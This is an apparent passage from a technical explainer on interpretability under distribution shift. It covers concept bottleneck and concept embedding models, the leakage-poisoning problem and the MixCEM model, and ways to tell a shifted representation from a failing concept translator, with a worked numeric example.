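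Changing the factor itself would be a stronger test. With an invertible translator, a researcher could reset the shifted factor to a value typical of the old data and count how many of the classifier's answers become correct. Concept bottleneck models allow a similar experiment, and its results suggest a difficulty.

### When correcting the concepts doesn't help

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then computes the class from them. A person can correct a wrong concept, and the model then recomputes the class. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied how well these corrections work when the pictures come from a different distribution from the training data.

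In the simplest version of the model, each concept is a single number, and a correction sets it to a fixed value for "present" or "absent". Once someone has corrected every concept, the final step receives only these fixed values and nothing from the picture itself, so accuracy is the same for noisy and clean pictures. But the named concepts may not be enough to determine the class.

Newer versions therefore let through information that no concept label covers. In a concept embedding model, each concept is a vector that also depends on the picture, so it can carry these extra details. This raises accuracy on ordinary pictures. But when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected every concept for bird photographs with added noise, accuracy stayed clearly lower than on clean photographs, and the vectors for noisy and clean photographs remained visibly separate. They call this leakage poisoning,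 because the extra information is itself out of distribution and correcting the concepts doesn't remove it.

Their own model, MixCEM, reduces the extra information when the concept prediction is uncertain. It represents a concept by a fixed vector g plus a part r(x) that depends on the picture:

c = g + (1 − H(p)) · r(x)

H(p) is the entropy in bits of the predicted probability p that the concept is present. At p = 0.5, H is 1 and the second part vanishes. About 53 percent of it remains at p = 0.9, and about 92 percent at p = 0.99. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that, on shifted pictures, corrections help this model considerably more than they help its competitors. The rule relies on shifted pictures making the concept predictions less certain, as the noise did. If a shift leads to confident mistakes, almost all of the extra information remains.

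An invertible translator could have the same problem, because its residual factor contains everything the named factors leave out. If a researcher resets the "indoors" factor of an ObjectNet photograph and the classifier is still wrong, the setting may have been irrelevant, or the residual factor may still hold values that did not occur in Ψ's training data. Replacing the residual factor with one from an ordinary picture of the same class would help distinguish these explanations, but the new residual factor could also supply the missing evidence for the class. To check for this, the researcher needs to make the same replacement without resetting "indoors" and compare the results.

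### Telling a changed representation from a failing translator

When a factor shifts but the concept in the pictures hasn't changed, the cause may be the classifier's layer or the translator. Suppose an animal's contours have a roundness of 0.6, which a two-entry layer represents as (z₁, z₂) = (0.6, 0). The translator computes roundness as z₁ − z₂, and Ψ outputs "cat" if z₁ is above 0.4. Two kinds of bad picture have different effects here.

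| Picture | z | Translated roundness | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | cat |
| Noisy | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.1 | cat |
| Foggy | (0.3, 0) | 0.3 | not cat |

The translated roundness falls with both noise and fog, although the animal is the same. Noise alters only an entry that Ψ ignores, so the translator is wrong but the classifier is unaffected. Fog weakens the entry that Ψ uses, so the classifier is wrong too. The size of the drop is misleading here, because roundness falls more with noise, which doesn't affect the classifier.

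The simplest check is to apply the suspected change to old pictures with known labels. If adding noise changes the size factor even though the object stays the same size, the factor can't be trusted on noisy data. If researchers can't reproduce the change, they have to label a sample of the new pictures and measure the translator's accuracy on it.

If the old translator fails, we can train a second one on the new data, with the classifier still frozen, to see whether the layer retains the concept. In the example, a new translator could recover 0.6 in both cases, by using z₁ alone for noise and doubling z₁ for fog. If fog instead gave every animal the same vector, no translator could recover the roundness. The second translator should be tested on pictures it hasn't seen, and against a control task with random labels, because a large translator can memorise a small sample.

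A successful second translator shows that the vectors still contain the information, but not that the classifier can use it. Like the old translator, Ψ was trained on the old data and may fail on the new vectors in the same way. To test this, a researcher can compare the class scores of matched clear and altered pictures, or edit the recovered concept and check whether the scores change as they did before. The FaceNet experiment has the same limitation, since training a new t on animals shows what the vectors contain but does not test whether FaceNet's own distances reflect it.

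An invertible translator T can help detect a change in the data even without labels. If training succeeded, the squared length of a translated vector with 64 entries averages 64 on ordinary pictures, with a standard deviation of about 11. An average of 150 on new pictures would mean that T is working far outside the region it learned. An average of 20 would be just as suspicious, because hardly any training vectors are that short. An average near 64 is weaker evidence that T still works, because a vector of typical length can represent the wrong concept.
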